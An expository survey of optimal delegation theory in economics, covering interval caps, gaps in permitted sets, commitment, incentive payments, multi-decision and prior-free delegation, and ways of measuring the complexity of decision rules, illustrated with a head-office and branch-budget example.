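# Complexity constraints in optimal delegation: what a principal gains and loses by limiting the size or transparency of an agent's decision rule

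## Delegation when the principal can restrict but not pay

Optimal delegation is the problem of how much freedom a principal, who has authority over a decision, should leave to an agent, who knows more about it but wants a slightly different outcome. The principal can rule out some actions in advance and let the agent choose among the rest, but cannot observe the fact on which the right decision depends or pay the agent for deciding well.

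Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, describe such situations in firms, regulation and politics. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, add the example of an investor who relies on a financial adviser whose pay does not depend on the investor's returns. In a courtroom, the judge can be the principal and the jury the agent. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, discuss juries that would rather convict on a lesser charge than reach no verdict. The judge's instructions forbid this compromise unless the jurors agree that the defendant committed the lesser offence.

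Most of this theory lets the principal impose any restriction, however intricate. In practice, restrictions have to fit into a contract or a staff manual that somebody has to read. A complexity constraint limits the size of a restriction, the size of the agent's decision rule, or how much of that rule the principal can understand. The principal's loss from the constraint is the difference between its payoffs without and with the limit, so the unlimited case has to be analyzed first.

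### A head office and a branch manager

Suppose a company's head office lets a branch manager set the branch's budget for the coming year. How much the branch can usefully spend depends on local demand, which the manager knows and head office does not. This private information is called the state. The useful amount is between zero and one million euros, and head office would like to spend that amount. The manager enjoys running a larger branch and would always like to spend 100,000 euros more. This difference between their preferred budgets is called the bias.

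A fixed budget makes no use of what the manager knows, but letting the manager choose the budget leads to overspending by 100,000 every year. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the general trade-off: the principal must give the agent discretion to make use of the agent's information, but the agent uses that discretion to move the decision away from what the principal wants.

Bengt Holmström gave the problem its standard form in his Stanford thesis in the late 1970s and in a 1984 chapter, *On the Theory of Delegation*. The principal first commits to a delegation set, which contains the actions the agent may take. The agent then observes the state and takes the action they like best from that set, and no payment depends on their choice. If action a in state s gives the principal a payoff of v(a, s) and the agent a payoff of u(a, s), the principal chooses the set D that maximises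 the expected value of v(a\*, s), where a\* is the action in D with the highest u(a, s).

If the permitted set contains only one action, the principal decides alone, and if it contains every action, the agent has full discretion. Interval delegation is an intermediate case that allows any action between a floor and a cap. All of these are compared with the first best, the payoff the principal would get if she knew what the agent knows and decided alone.

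Much depends on head office's commitment to the permitted set. When the manager asks for 600,000, head office can infer that the useful figure is 500,000 and would then like to cut the budget. A manager who expects the cut will ask for a different amount. Holmström rules out the cut by assuming that the agent gets whatever they choose from the permitted set.

Holmström also takes the agent's knowledge as given. When the agent already knows the state, a smaller bias is always better for the principal. Ball and Gao instead let the agent choose how much effort to spend learning the state, and for a range of effort costs the principal then does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one.

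### Why a reporting rule amounts to a permitted set

Head office can give an informed manager a list of allowed budgets to choose from. It would gain nothing by instead asking for a report on local demand and publishing a formula that turns each report into a budget, as long as the formula involves no lottery.

The formula assigns a budget r(m) to each report m. The manager knows the formula, so choosing the most favourable report amounts to choosing the most favourable budget from the set the formula can produce. If head office instead let the manager choose directly from that set, the manager would end up with the same budget in each state as under the formula. Conversely, head office can turn any permitted set of budgets into a formula by granting whichever budget in the set the manager names.

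Ball and Gao note that the equivalence holds for any deterministic rule on any set of messages. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) observe in *Optimal delegation* that this is also why designing a contract without contingent payments reduces to choosing a set.

Suppose head office tries to correct for the manager's bias by announcing that it will deduct 100,000 from every request. A manager who wants 600,000 now requests 700,000. The deduction changes only the amount requested, because the manager can still obtain the same set of budgets. The length of a rulebook is therefore a poor guide to how much it restricts, since two hundred clauses can permit the same set of decisions as a single line.

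### Three benchmark losses

Much of the literature uses one numerical example, the branch budget in millions of euros. The state s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal's loss from action a is (a − s)², and the agent's is (a − s − b)², where b > 0 is the bias. The principal's first-best loss is zero.

If the principal decides alone, the best choice is the middle of the range, a = 1/2. The expected loss is then the variance of the state:

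∫₀¹ (1/2 − s)² ds = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833.

Under full discretion the agent chooses s + b. This action differs from the principal's ideal by b in every state, so the principal's loss is b², or 0.0100 when b = 0.1.

Now let the principal set a cap c and allow everything below it. In states up to c − b the agent takes s + b and the principal loses b². In all higher states the agent would like more than c and has to settle for c. The expected loss is

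L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − s)² ds, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which works out as b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3. Its derivative is b² − (1 − c)², so the loss falls until c reaches 1 − b and rises after that. Putting c = 1 − b back in gives

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

or 0.0087 for b = 0.1. The formula holds for biases up to 1/2. Beyond that the principal does best to decide alone.

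In the branch, head office sets a cap of 900,000. The manager gets the budget they want whenever the useful amount is below 800,000. Above that point the branch spends 900,000, which is too much in some states and too little in others but right on average. The cap reduces the average loss in that top fifth of states from 0.0100 to 0.0033. In Ball and Gao's condition for more general distributions, the best cap is the action the principal would choose knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind.

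At this small bias, nearly all of the gain comes from delegating the decision. Full discretion removes 88% of head office's loss from deciding alone, and adding the cap removes less than two percentage points more. With a larger bias, most of the gain comes from the cap. Once b exceeds about 0.29, full discretion is worse than no delegation, but delegating with a cap is still better than not delegating for every bias below 1/2.

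Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no more complex rule beats a simple cap in this example, even if the rule can answer a report with a lottery over actions. Lotteries are worth considering because the agent dislikes uncertainty about the action, so the principal could use them to penalize high requests.

Suppose the principal uses variance in the action as a fine, and lowers the average action by a small amount δ in all states up to some t. The principal gains (2b − δ)δt from the lower average. To keep the agent from overstating the state, the variance must grow with the state until it reaches 2δt, and it cannot fall in any state above t. This variance also reduces the principal's payoff, by at least (2 − t)δt. Since 2b is at most 1 and 2 − t is more than 1, the loss exceeds the gain.

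That result depends on the shape of the payoffs. Kovac and Mylovanov (2006), in *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers*, constructed a case in which lotteries come arbitrarily close to the first best and strictly beat every deterministic rule. They also showed that with squared losses and a regularity condition on the state and the bias, the best rule is deterministic.

### What commitment is worth

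Without commitment, delegation becomes cheap talk: the agent sends a message that has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody, and the principal then does whatever looks best. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that under standard assumptions the agent reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. Anesi and Seidmann describe delegation as the same game, except that the principal moves first and commits to a response.

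With b = 0.1, a single message can separate at most two intervals, with the boundary at s = 0.3. If the manager reports "low", head office spends 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, and if the manager reports "high", it spends 0.65. A manager who sees s = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two amounts, and so is indifferent between the reports. Any other boundary would tempt some managers to misreport. The expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. That is about three times the loss under full discretion, although the manager's knowledge and wishes are the same in both cases.

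Longer conversations barely reduce the loss. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no exchange of non-binding messages, even through a neutral mediator, can bring it below b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.1 that bound is 0.03, and two rounds of talk are enough to reach it.

| Bias b | Principal decides alone | Best non-binding advice | Full discretion | Cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
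| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The advice column assumes the best possible mediator, but full discretion still beats mediated advice until the bias reaches 1/4. This fits Dessein's (2002) more general finding in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal prefers handing over control to communicating as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

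Many real principals can make only limited commitments. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies a principal who can permanently rule out some actions but remains free to choose among the rest, whatever the agent recommends. In the paper's example of university tenure, the university restricts itself to promotion or dismissal but does not commit to following the department's advice. A principal with this limited commitment does better than one with no commitment and worse than one with full commitment.

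Kolotilin and colleagues also found that such a principal may want fewer options than it could credibly keep. If two options are close together, the principal is tempted to switch from the recommended one to its neighbour, and the agent distorts the recommendation in response. Spacing the options out restores credibility but can push some to extremes where they are of little use. A short list can then be better than a long one even when the long one takes no more effort to write or read.

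### What payments would change

An incentive contract ties payments to the agent's actions or their outcomes. Suppose the branch manager weighs money one for one against the squared loss, and head office charges the manager 2b for each unit of budget. The manager then minimises (a − s − b)² + 2ba, which equals (a − s)² plus terms that do not depend on a. The manager therefore chooses a = s, the budget head office itself would have chosen. A fixed allowance could refund the average charge without affecting this choice. This single price achieves the first-best action in every state, whereas the best permitted set still leaves a loss of 0.0087.

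So the remaining loss in Holmström's model comes as much from the lack of payments as from the hidden state. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, study a middle case in which payments are limited but the principal can demand pointless paperwork for certain actions. For example, head office might require a long written justification for any budget above 800,000. The principal has to compensate the agent for this paperwork, because otherwise the agent would not take the job, but the best contract can still include it.

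### Where complexity comes in

In the uniform example, a limit on complexity would not hurt the principal, since a single number describes the best permitted set. Other distributions of the state, or a bias that varies with it, can call for sets with gaps, which take longer to describe. A principal with full commitment cannot gain from a limit on the length of that description, because the principal could always have chosen a short one. It is less obvious whether the principal gains or loses when the limit falls on the agent's own decision rule, or when the principal can inspect only part of that rule before deciding what to forbid. If the principal does lose in these cases, or when restrictions must be simple, how large is the loss?

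## The best permitted set when complexity costs nothing

A principal with no limit on complexity can permit any set of actions, such as a range, a list, or several ranges with gaps between them. In the branch example, a range with a cap was best. In other cases, how much the principal loses by having to keep the set simple depends largely on whether the principal can gain by banning actions in the middle of the range.

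### What a gap does

Suppose head office lets the branch manager spend anything up to 900,000 euros except amounts between 500,000 and 700,000. In a year when the manager wants to spend 550,000, the closest permitted budget is 500,000, and in a year when the manager wants 650,000, it is 700,000. Since the manager's preferred budget is always 100,000 too high, head office gains when the gap lowers the budget and loses when the gap raises it.

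In the uniform example, the cuts and the increases are equally likely and equally large, so the average overspend in the affected years is still 100,000. But the overspend now varies between zero and 200,000, and this variation raises the average squared loss. If the gap has width w, the average loss in the affected years rises from b² to b² + w²/12. These years occur with probability w, so the gap adds w³/12 to the overall loss. Here the gap adds about 0.0007 to the 0.0087 lost without it.

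Other distributions can make a gap worthwhile. Label each state by the agent's favourite action y, and let f(y) be the probability density of y and b(y) the bias. A narrow gap around y changes the principal's loss by approximately

(w³/12) × [f(y) + (b(y)f(y))′],

where the prime denotes the derivative with respect to y. The term f(y) is the cost of the extra variation. The other term compares the cuts with the increases. It is negative if b(y)f(y) falls as y rises, which happens when the states just above the middle of the gap are less likely than those just below it, or when the agent is less biased in them. The gap pays if this advantage outweighs the cost of variation. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, derive the same trade-off for more general payoffs.

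With a constant bias, a narrow gap in the permitted set helps the principal only where f′/f is below −1/b. At b = 0.1, the density has to fall by more than 63% for every additional 100,000 euros. If demand followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200,000, this would happen only more than two standard deviations above the mean. The best cap would already bind from about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, so no narrow gap below the cap would help.

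### When an interval is best

For squared losses, Alonso and Matouschek found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for an interval to be the best permitted set. Amador and Bagwell extended them to other payoffs. Let p(y) be the principal's ideal action when the agent's favourite is y, so that b(y) = y − p(y). With squared losses and a smooth density, the interval from a floor L to a cap H is best exactly when:

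- f(y) + (b(y)f(y))′ ≥ 0 for every y between L and H;
- E[p(Y) | Y ≥ y] ≤ y for every y above H, with equality at H;
- E[p(Y) | Y ≤ y] ≥ y for every y below L, with equality at L.

The condition on the range between L and H ensures that the principal cannot gain by leaving a gap in the permitted set. The condition on the cap requires that a principal who knows only that the agent's favourite action is y or higher would not want to go beyond y, so she has no reason to add an action above the cap. The equality at H makes the cap right on average over the states in which it binds. The floor condition is the same with the directions reversed. If the agent never wants to go below the floor, it requires only that the principal want no more than the agent does in the lowest state.

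In the uniform example, y is equally likely to fall anywhere between b and 1 + b, and p(y) = y − b. The density and the bias are constant, so the expression in the first condition equals 1. Given that the agent's favourite is at least y, the principal's ideal action averages (y + 1 − b)/2, which is at most y exactly when y is at least 1 − b, the cap found earlier. In the lowest state, the principal wants 0 and the agent wants b, so no floor is needed.

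For more general payoffs, Amador and Bagwell write the agent's payoff as ya + k(a) and the principal's as v(a, y), where a is the action. They define κ as the lowest value of v_aa/k″, the curvature of the principal's payoff relative to the agent's. The no-gap condition becomes that

κF(y) − v_a f(y)

must not fall anywhere between the bounds. F is the cumulative distribution of y, and v_a is the principal's marginal payoff at the agent's favourite action. The cap condition becomes κ(y − H) ≥ E[v_a | Y ≥ y], with v_a now taken at the capped action, again with equality at y = H. A low κ makes these conditions harder to satisfy, because a principal who minds variation less has less reason to avoid gaps. The conditions are always sufficient, and with a smooth density they are also necessary if the ratio of curvatures is constant. Squared losses are the case κ = 1.

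Many common distributions satisfy the conditions. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, Kleiner (2026) proved that with squared losses and a constant bias, an interval or a single action is best whenever the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. Uniform, normal and exponential densities all have this property. With a log-concave density, f′/f never increases, so gaps help the principal only above some threshold, if at all, and there the principal can impose a cap instead. Kleiner's result holds even if the principal may use lotteries.

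Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate maximum tariffs instead of exact ones, and many then charge less than the maximum. Amador and Bagwell model these agreements as delegation, with the importing government as the agent. That government privately learns how much political pressure its domestic industry is exerting, while the agreement is meant to maximize the joint welfare of both governments. In their standard trade models, a cap is the best agreement if higher pressure is never less likely than lower pressure and the importing government's payoff is at most twice as curved as the joint payoff. The room to set tariffs below the cap has economic value. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted maximum.

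Price regulation has a similar solution. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, study a regulator who does not know a monopolist's costs and decides which prices it may charge. If demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, the regulator does best with a price cap. The cap has to be higher if the firm can shut down instead of operating at a loss.

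In all these cases, the best restriction takes at most two numbers to write down, and usually one, so requiring restrictions to be short would not make the principal worse off.

### The ally principle

In the uniform example, the manager gets their favourite budget if it lies between b and 1 − b. This range is 800,000 euros wide at a bias of 100,000 and 400,000 wide at a bias of 300,000, and it disappears at 500,000. The principal grants more discretion the closer the agent's preferences are to the principal's, a pattern political scientists call the ally principle. Ball and Gao show that it extends to a broad class of distributions and payoffs, in which raising the agent's bias in every state lowers the best cap.

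Closer preferences also tend to make the best rule simpler. As the bias shrinks, the term (b(y)f(y))′ usually shrinks with it, while the loss from variation, f(y), stays the same, so gaps in the permitted set stop benefiting the principal. This agrees with Alonso and Matouschek's result that the interval conditions hold when preferences are sufficiently aligned. Their *Relational Delegation* (2004) obtains a similar result without formal commitment, in a model where a long-lived principal deals with a series of short-lived agents. In that model, a simple threshold rule is best for small biases under almost all distributions of the state.

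So an intricate rule is most likely to be worth having when the principal and agent disagree a lot, or when their disagreement varies sharply across states.

### When the best set has gaps

Some real permitted sets are lists. In *Generalized Delegation*, Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) mention hospitals that ask volunteers to choose from fixed shifts and charities that suggest a few donation amounts.

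One reason to use a list is that the state can take only a few values. Suppose a branch can usefully spend 0, 250,000, 500,000, 750,000 or 1 million euros, with equal probability. If head office permits exactly these five budgets, a manager with a bias of 100,000 always chooses the right one, because the next budget up is further from their favourite, and head office gets its first best. If head office has to permit an interval instead, the manager overspends in four of the five states. The same list works for every bias below 125,000, so within that range a manager with a smaller bias gets no additional budgets to choose from. Anesi and Seidmann show more generally that with finitely many states the best permitted sets differ in structure from Holmström's, and that they converge to his as the number of states grows.

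Gaps can also be useful when the principal wants the action to respond more strongly to the state than the agent does. Melumad and Shibano analyzed this case in 1991, and Amador and colleagues restate their result. The agent's favourite action y is uniform between 0 and 1, and the principal's ideal action is αy + k. The bias is y − αy − k, and the expression that determines whether a gap helps the principal becomes 2 − α. If α is greater than 2, a narrow gap helps wherever the principal puts it. If k is also between 1 − α and 0, the best set contains only two actions, both outside the range of the agent's favourites.

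For example, let the action be a change in the branch's budget, with α = 3 and k = −1. In the worst market, head office wants to cut the budget by 1 million euros, while the manager wants to leave it unchanged. In the best market, head office wants to add 2 million, while the manager wants to add 1 million. Head office does best by allowing only a cut of 250,000 or an increase of 1.25 million. The manager would not freely choose either in any market, but picks the increase in exactly the markets where head office prefers it to the cut. Permitting moderate changes would let the manager avoid the large adjustments that head office wants.

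Amador and colleagues also solve a case in which the best set consists of two ranges separated by a gap. The manager's favourite budget is again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 million euros. Head office wants to spend nothing on the branch in weak markets and 1 million in strong ones, and its preferred budget rises quickly in between. If this rise covers the middle quarter of the states, the best set allows budgets up to about 73,000 euros and budgets from about 927,000 to 1 million. The manager can still make small adjustments at either end, but cannot choose a budget in the gap.

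These examples show how much it can cost to insist on an interval:

| Setting | Best permitted set | Its loss | Loss from the best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform state, constant bias of 0.1 | Anything up to 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| Five possible states, constant bias of 0.1 | Five budgets | 0 | 0.0080 |
| Principal responds three times as strongly | −0.25 and 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.3333 |
| Principal wants nearly all or nothing | 0 to 0.073 and 0.927 to 1 | 0.0165 | 0.0469 |

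In the all-or-nothing case, the loss from the best interval is nearly three times that from the best set, which takes only two more numbers to describe. Head office could instead use two numbers to permit just two budgets, 62,500 and 937,500 euros, which gives a loss of 0.0169, less than 3% above the minimum. Limiting the length of a rule can therefore do much less harm than requiring it to be an interval.

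The number of gaps has no upper limit. Amador and colleagues repeat the all-or-nothing pattern over a longer range of states, so that head office wants the budget to climb in a series of steps. Each repetition adds another gap to the best set, which makes the set longer to describe.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk found conditions for sets made of two intervals by turning delegation into a persuasion problem. In a persuasion problem, the agent may take any action but does not know the state, and the principal decides what to reveal about it. For example, a school decides how much employers learn about exam marks when it converts them into grades. They proved that the two problems are equivalent once actions and states switch roles. Each permitted action then becomes a grade boundary, so a short list of permitted actions corresponds to a coarse grading scale.

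The switch of roles is essential. Suppose an agent wants to match a state that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the principal reveals only whether the state is above 1/3, the agent chooses 1/6 below that point and 2/3 above it. If the agent knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, the agent switches actions at 5/12, halfway between the two.

### Several decisions at once

So far the principal has delegated one decision. If the same agent makes several, the principal can link them, so that choosing more in one means choosing less in another. Suppose one manager sets the budgets of two branches. Demand is uniformly distributed at each branch and independent across them, the manager's bias is b for each budget, and head office's loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

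If the manager's bias is 500,000 euros or more, separate caps are useless, and the best rule that treats the branches separately fixes each budget at 500,000, for a loss of 0.1667. Head office can halve this loss by fixing only the total at 1 million and letting the manager divide it, because the manager wants to overspend by the same amount in both branches and so has no bias about the difference between them. The loss is then 0.0833, whatever the size of the bias. Kleiner proved that this single-number rule is optimal here, even among rules that use lotteries.

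Smaller biases require a more complicated set. At a bias of 250,000, the best separate caps are 750,000 per branch and give a loss of 0.0833. A cap of about 1.15 million on the total reduces the loss to 0.064. But Kleiner proved that no closed convex permitted set is optimal for any bias between 0 and 500,000. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members, and both kinds of cap produce convex sets. The best set has a curved boundary, which Kleiner describes with a second-order differential equation.

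The curve comes from the same logic as a single cap. A cap on one decision has to be right on average over the states in which it binds. With two decisions, each point on the boundary has to meet a similar condition over the states that lead the manager to choose it. These states vary along the boundary, and so does the rate at which the manager may trade money for one branch against money for the other. The principal therefore loses something by keeping the rule simple, even with uniform states and a constant bias.

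A simple rule can be more effective when it covers more decisions. If one manager runs ten such branches and head office fixes the total at 5 million, the loss per branch is 1/120 (0.0083), whatever the bias. This is slightly less than the loss from a separate cap for each branch when the bias is 100,000. Kleiner cites Alex Frankel's more general result that, as the number of independent decisions grows, a suitable cap on a weighted sum brings the principal's payoff per decision arbitrarily close to the first best.

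Kleiner shows that if the principal cares little about the decisions on which she and the agent agree, every optimal rule uses lotteries, so no permitted set is optimal. Making the decisions on which they agree risky harms her little and discourages the agent from exaggerating in the decisions on which they disagree.

### Banning the safe choice

In the models above, the agent already knows the state. If learning it takes effort, a gap in the permitted set can motivate the agent to investigate. Ball and Gao trace this idea to a 2005 model by Dezső Szalay, in which the agent has no bias but may be reluctant to investigate. The principal bans the middle of the range because an agent who has learned nothing would choose it.

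For example, suppose the state is uniform and the agent is unbiased. An uninformed agent who may choose freely takes 1/2 and loses 1/12 on average, while an informed agent loses nothing, so learning the state is worth 1/12, or 0.0833. If the principal bans all actions between 0.4 and 0.6, an uninformed agent takes 0.4 or 0.6 and loses 0.0933 on average. An informed agent loses only when the state falls in the gap, for an average loss of 0.0007. The value of learning the state therefore rises by 11%, to 0.0927.

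The gap helps the principal only if it raises the agent's effort enough. In Ball and Gao's main example, which comes from Szalay, the agent fails to learn the state with probability e^(−Δ/c), where Δ is the value of learning and c measures the cost of effort. At c = 0.05, the gap reduces the probability of failure from 19% to 16%. The principal's loss falls from 0.0157 to 0.0152, even though the gap makes the decision worse whether or not the agent learns the state. If c is above 1/12, effort responds too little for a small gap to help.

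Ball and Gao add a bias to this model. With a uniform state and a bias of no more than 1/4, the best permitted set always has a gap around the action that an uninformed agent would like best. It also has a higher cap than an informed agent would get, because the freedom to take high actions makes information more valuable to the agent. When the bias is large, allowing such high actions harms the principal too much, and the best set is often a plain interval that leaves out the uninformed agent's favourite action. For some levels of the effort needed to become informed, the best set is instead an interval plus one isolated action that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent takes this action only after learning that the state is very high, and having the option gives them another reason to investigate.

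This also explains why a slightly biased agent can be better for the principal than an unbiased one. If the two agree on the best uninformed decision, banning it hurts both. With a small bias, their best uninformed decisions differ, so the principal can ban the agent's and keep her own. In the uniform example, the ideal bias is never more than about 0.045, so the ally principle fails only for agents whose preferences are close to the principal's.

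### When the principal does not know the odds

The best cap and the case for a gap both depend on how likely each state is. A company entering a new market may have no basis for estimating those probabilities. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows only the range of possible states and the agent's bias. She wants to minimize her expected loss in whichever state is worst for her.

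If the principal has to choose one fixed permitted set, a simple one is enough. He et al. show that with states between 0 and 1, full discretion is optimal for biases b up to 1/2, and a fixed action of 1/2 is optimal for larger ones. Any fixed set that lets the action respond to the state exposes her to the agent's full bias in some state, so her worst-case loss is at least b². The cap of 0.9 from the branch example leaves the worst-case loss unchanged.

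The principal can do better by choosing the permitted set at random. In the best random rule, a low default action is always available and the actions just above it are always banned. Beyond this gap, the agent may also get a range of further actions, with a floor and a cap that the principal draws by lot. The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1−1/b)),

and the gap extends up to 2b − a₀, the point at which an agent in the lowest state would be indifferent between leaving the default and keeping it. At b = 1/2, the default is 0.41 and no action between 0.41 and 0.59 is ever available. An agent whose favourite action is only slightly above the default keeps the default, because the next option is too far away. The random floor and cap spread the remaining losses more evenly across the higher states.

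The worst-case loss under this rule is a₀². Its advantage over a fixed set depends heavily on the bias:

| Bias b | Best fixed set | Best random rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0594 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 | 33% |

The elaborate rule is hardly worth using when the bias is small, and when the bias is large, a much simpler lottery achieves most of the benefit. He and his colleagues give an example for b = 1/2 in which the principal fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise permits any action between 1/2 and 1. This lowers the worst-case loss to 0.1875, a reduction about three quarters as large as the best random rule achieves.

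## What makes a decision rule simple or transparent

Head office's cap of 900,000 euros is specified by one number but permits infinitely many budgets. The list for a branch with five possible levels of demand takes five numbers and permits only five budgets. Which rule is simpler therefore depends on what one counts, and a result about one count may not hold for another. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer (2022), in *Simplicity in Auctions Revisited*, see little hope of a formal definition that sharply separates simple rules from complex ones. Economists and computer scientists instead use several measures, some to limit the restriction that the principal can impose and others to limit the rule that the agent can follow.

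### Counting actions and counting parameters

The simplest measure of a decision rule's complexity is the number of actions it permits. Hart and Nisan proposed this measure for price lists in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013), calling it "menu size" and acknowledging that it is very crude. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits the agent needs to name a choice. A manager choosing among 1,000 budgets needs about ten bits, and doubling the list adds one more. If the agent may choose any value in an interval, no finite number of bits is enough.

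The number of parameters is how many numbers it takes to specify the permitted set once both parties know its general form. A cap takes one, and a floor with a cap takes two. Listing ten unrelated budgets takes ten numbers, but "every multiple of 100,000 up to 900,000" permits ten budgets, including zero, and takes only two.

The number of values needed to state a rule and the number of options it offers differ more when the agent chooses several things at once. Babaioff and his colleagues give the example of a shop that prices each item separately. With 20 items, the shop needs 20 prices, but the customer can choose among 1,048,575 bundles. They propose measuring complexity by how many simple steps the customer needs to find the best choice. By that measure, separate prices are very simple.

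A short rule can still be hard to use. Suppose head office lets a manager fund any 10 of 20 proposed projects. If the projects' values add up, the manager picks the 10 most valuable. If the projects overlap, so that each adds less when others are already funded, the manager may have to compare a large share of the 184,756 possible combinations. Babaioff and his colleagues proved that when values overlap in this way, the number of questions about value needed to find the best set of a given size can grow exponentially with the number of items.

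A rule's simplicity also depends on whether one counts the actions it offers or only the actions anyone takes. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia, 2026) discusses two-part tariffs, which consist of a fixed fee and a price per unit. Such a tariff offers infinitely many quantities, but a buyer who values every unit equally takes either nothing or the maximum. Likewise, under a cap of 900,000, the manager of the branch with five levels of demand uses only five budgets.

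### Counting contingencies

A permitted set in Holmström's model is the same in every state. If a court can verify some events, a contract can make the agent's obligations depend on them. The number of contingencies is the number of situations the contract distinguishes.

In *Costly Contracting in a Long-Term Relationship* (2003), Battigalli and Maggi build contracts from elementary sentences, each describing one event or one action. In their airport example, the principal wants the agent to search a passenger's bag if and only if the bag is red. A contingent clause requiring this uses two sentences, one for the colour and one for the search. A rigid clause, "search the bag", uses one, and leaving the decision to the agent uses none.

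Twenty contingent clauses about unrelated events use 40 sentences and distinguish more than a million combinations of events. A cost per sentence therefore measures complexity very differently from the cost per contingency in Ronald Dye's earlier model. Battigalli and Maggi compare one contingent contract with a series of short contracts, each written after the parties have seen what happened. If sentences are costly, the contingent contract can be better because it describes the actions only once. With Dye's costs, the series is typically better.

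In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) distinguish rigidity, where the agent's obligations respond too little to events, from discretion, where the contract does not specify the agent's behaviour in enough detail. In the 2003 model, unlike in Holmström's, the agent has no private information and always wants the opposite of what the principal wants, so the only benefit of discretion is that it costs nothing to write.

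### The size of the agent's rule

An agent's decision rule turns what the agent observes into an action. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, study rules that decide who gets job training based on facts such as education and past earnings. They let the policymaker restrict the choice to a particular class of rules, for example to keep the rule cheap to apply or easy to interpret. There are several ways to measure the size of such a rule or class.

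The number of inputs is the number of facts that can change the decision. A rule that uses only education and past earnings has two inputs.

The depth of a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, is the largest number of questions that any one person has to answer. A tree of depth three sorts people into at most eight groups. A tree of depth ten can contain 1,023 questions, though each person answers at most ten.

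A rule's description length is the number of bits in the shortest text that fully specifies it in a fixed language. It depends on the language, but not on how wordy a particular version of the rule is.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a property of a class of yes-or-no rules, not of a single rule. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. An example is the class of rules "offer training to everyone who earns less than t", where t can vary. For one person, some values of t give a yes and others give a no. For two people with different earnings, no t offers training to the higher earner but not the lower one, so the VC dimension is one. If the rule can set both a lower and an upper limit on earnings, the VC dimension is two. The larger the VC dimension, the more past cases it generally takes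 to pick a good rule from the class.

VC dimension often rises with the number of parameters, but not always. The class "say yes if sin(tx) is positive" has one parameter, t, and an infinite VC dimension. For any number of cases, one can choose values of x so that adjusting t finely enough produces any pattern of answers.

### Which rules people find costly to follow

None of these measures was designed to predict how hard a rule is for a person to follow. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, measured that difficulty directly by asking 275 people, mostly undergraduates, how much they would pay to avoid following various rules.

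The subjects first followed 14 rules, such as "choose x until you see b, then switch to y forever". For each rule, a computer showed them 20 random letters one at a time, and they had to type the correct response to each. They then named the lowest payment for which they would follow the rule again instead of typing the same letter repeatedly for $2. The computer drew a payment between $2 and $6, and a subject got the harder rule only if the payment was at least the amount they had named, so subjects did best by answering truthfully. The cost of the rule to each person is the amount they named minus $2.

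Oprea described each rule as a machine that is always in one of several modes and switches between them when certain letters appear. (Computer scientists call the modes "states", but these are unrelated to the state in a delegation problem.) The example above has two modes. Each extra mode raised the average cost by about 24 cents, and each extra kind of switch by about 12 cents. Ending in a permanent mode, such as "y forever", lowered the cost by about as much as removing a mode. Average costs ranged from $0.69 to $1.79.

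How a rule was written affected its cost even when the behaviour it required stayed the same. One rule told subjects to choose x until they saw b, then y until they saw a, and then to start over. Another spelled out this cycle twice before starting over. The two rules require the same responses, so they have the same description length. Yet the short version cost $1.00 on average and the long one $1.79, so subjects did not simplify the long version for themselves. The number of words had no significant effect on cost once Oprea controlled for the structure of the rules.

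Other rules were easier than their structure suggests. "Switch after you have seen b three times" needs as many modes as one of the hardest rules in the experiment, but it cost $1.23, compared with $1.73 for the harder rule, apparently because people can count.

Fear of making mistakes explains little of this. Subjects made mistakes about equally often with the short and long versions of the same rule, and the results were almost identical among people who rarely made mistakes. After following a rule ten more times, careful subjects valued avoiding it about 48 cents less, but half of that reduction disappeared when Oprea changed only the letters in the rule. An organization that keeps rewording its rules may therefore lose much of what its staff have learned.

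Some subjects had to work out a rule's final response in their heads instead of following the rule step by step. This raised the average cost by 30 cents, more than an additional mode did. A principal who reads an agent's rule to predict what the agent will do faces a similar task, so a rule that is tolerable to follow may be harder to check.

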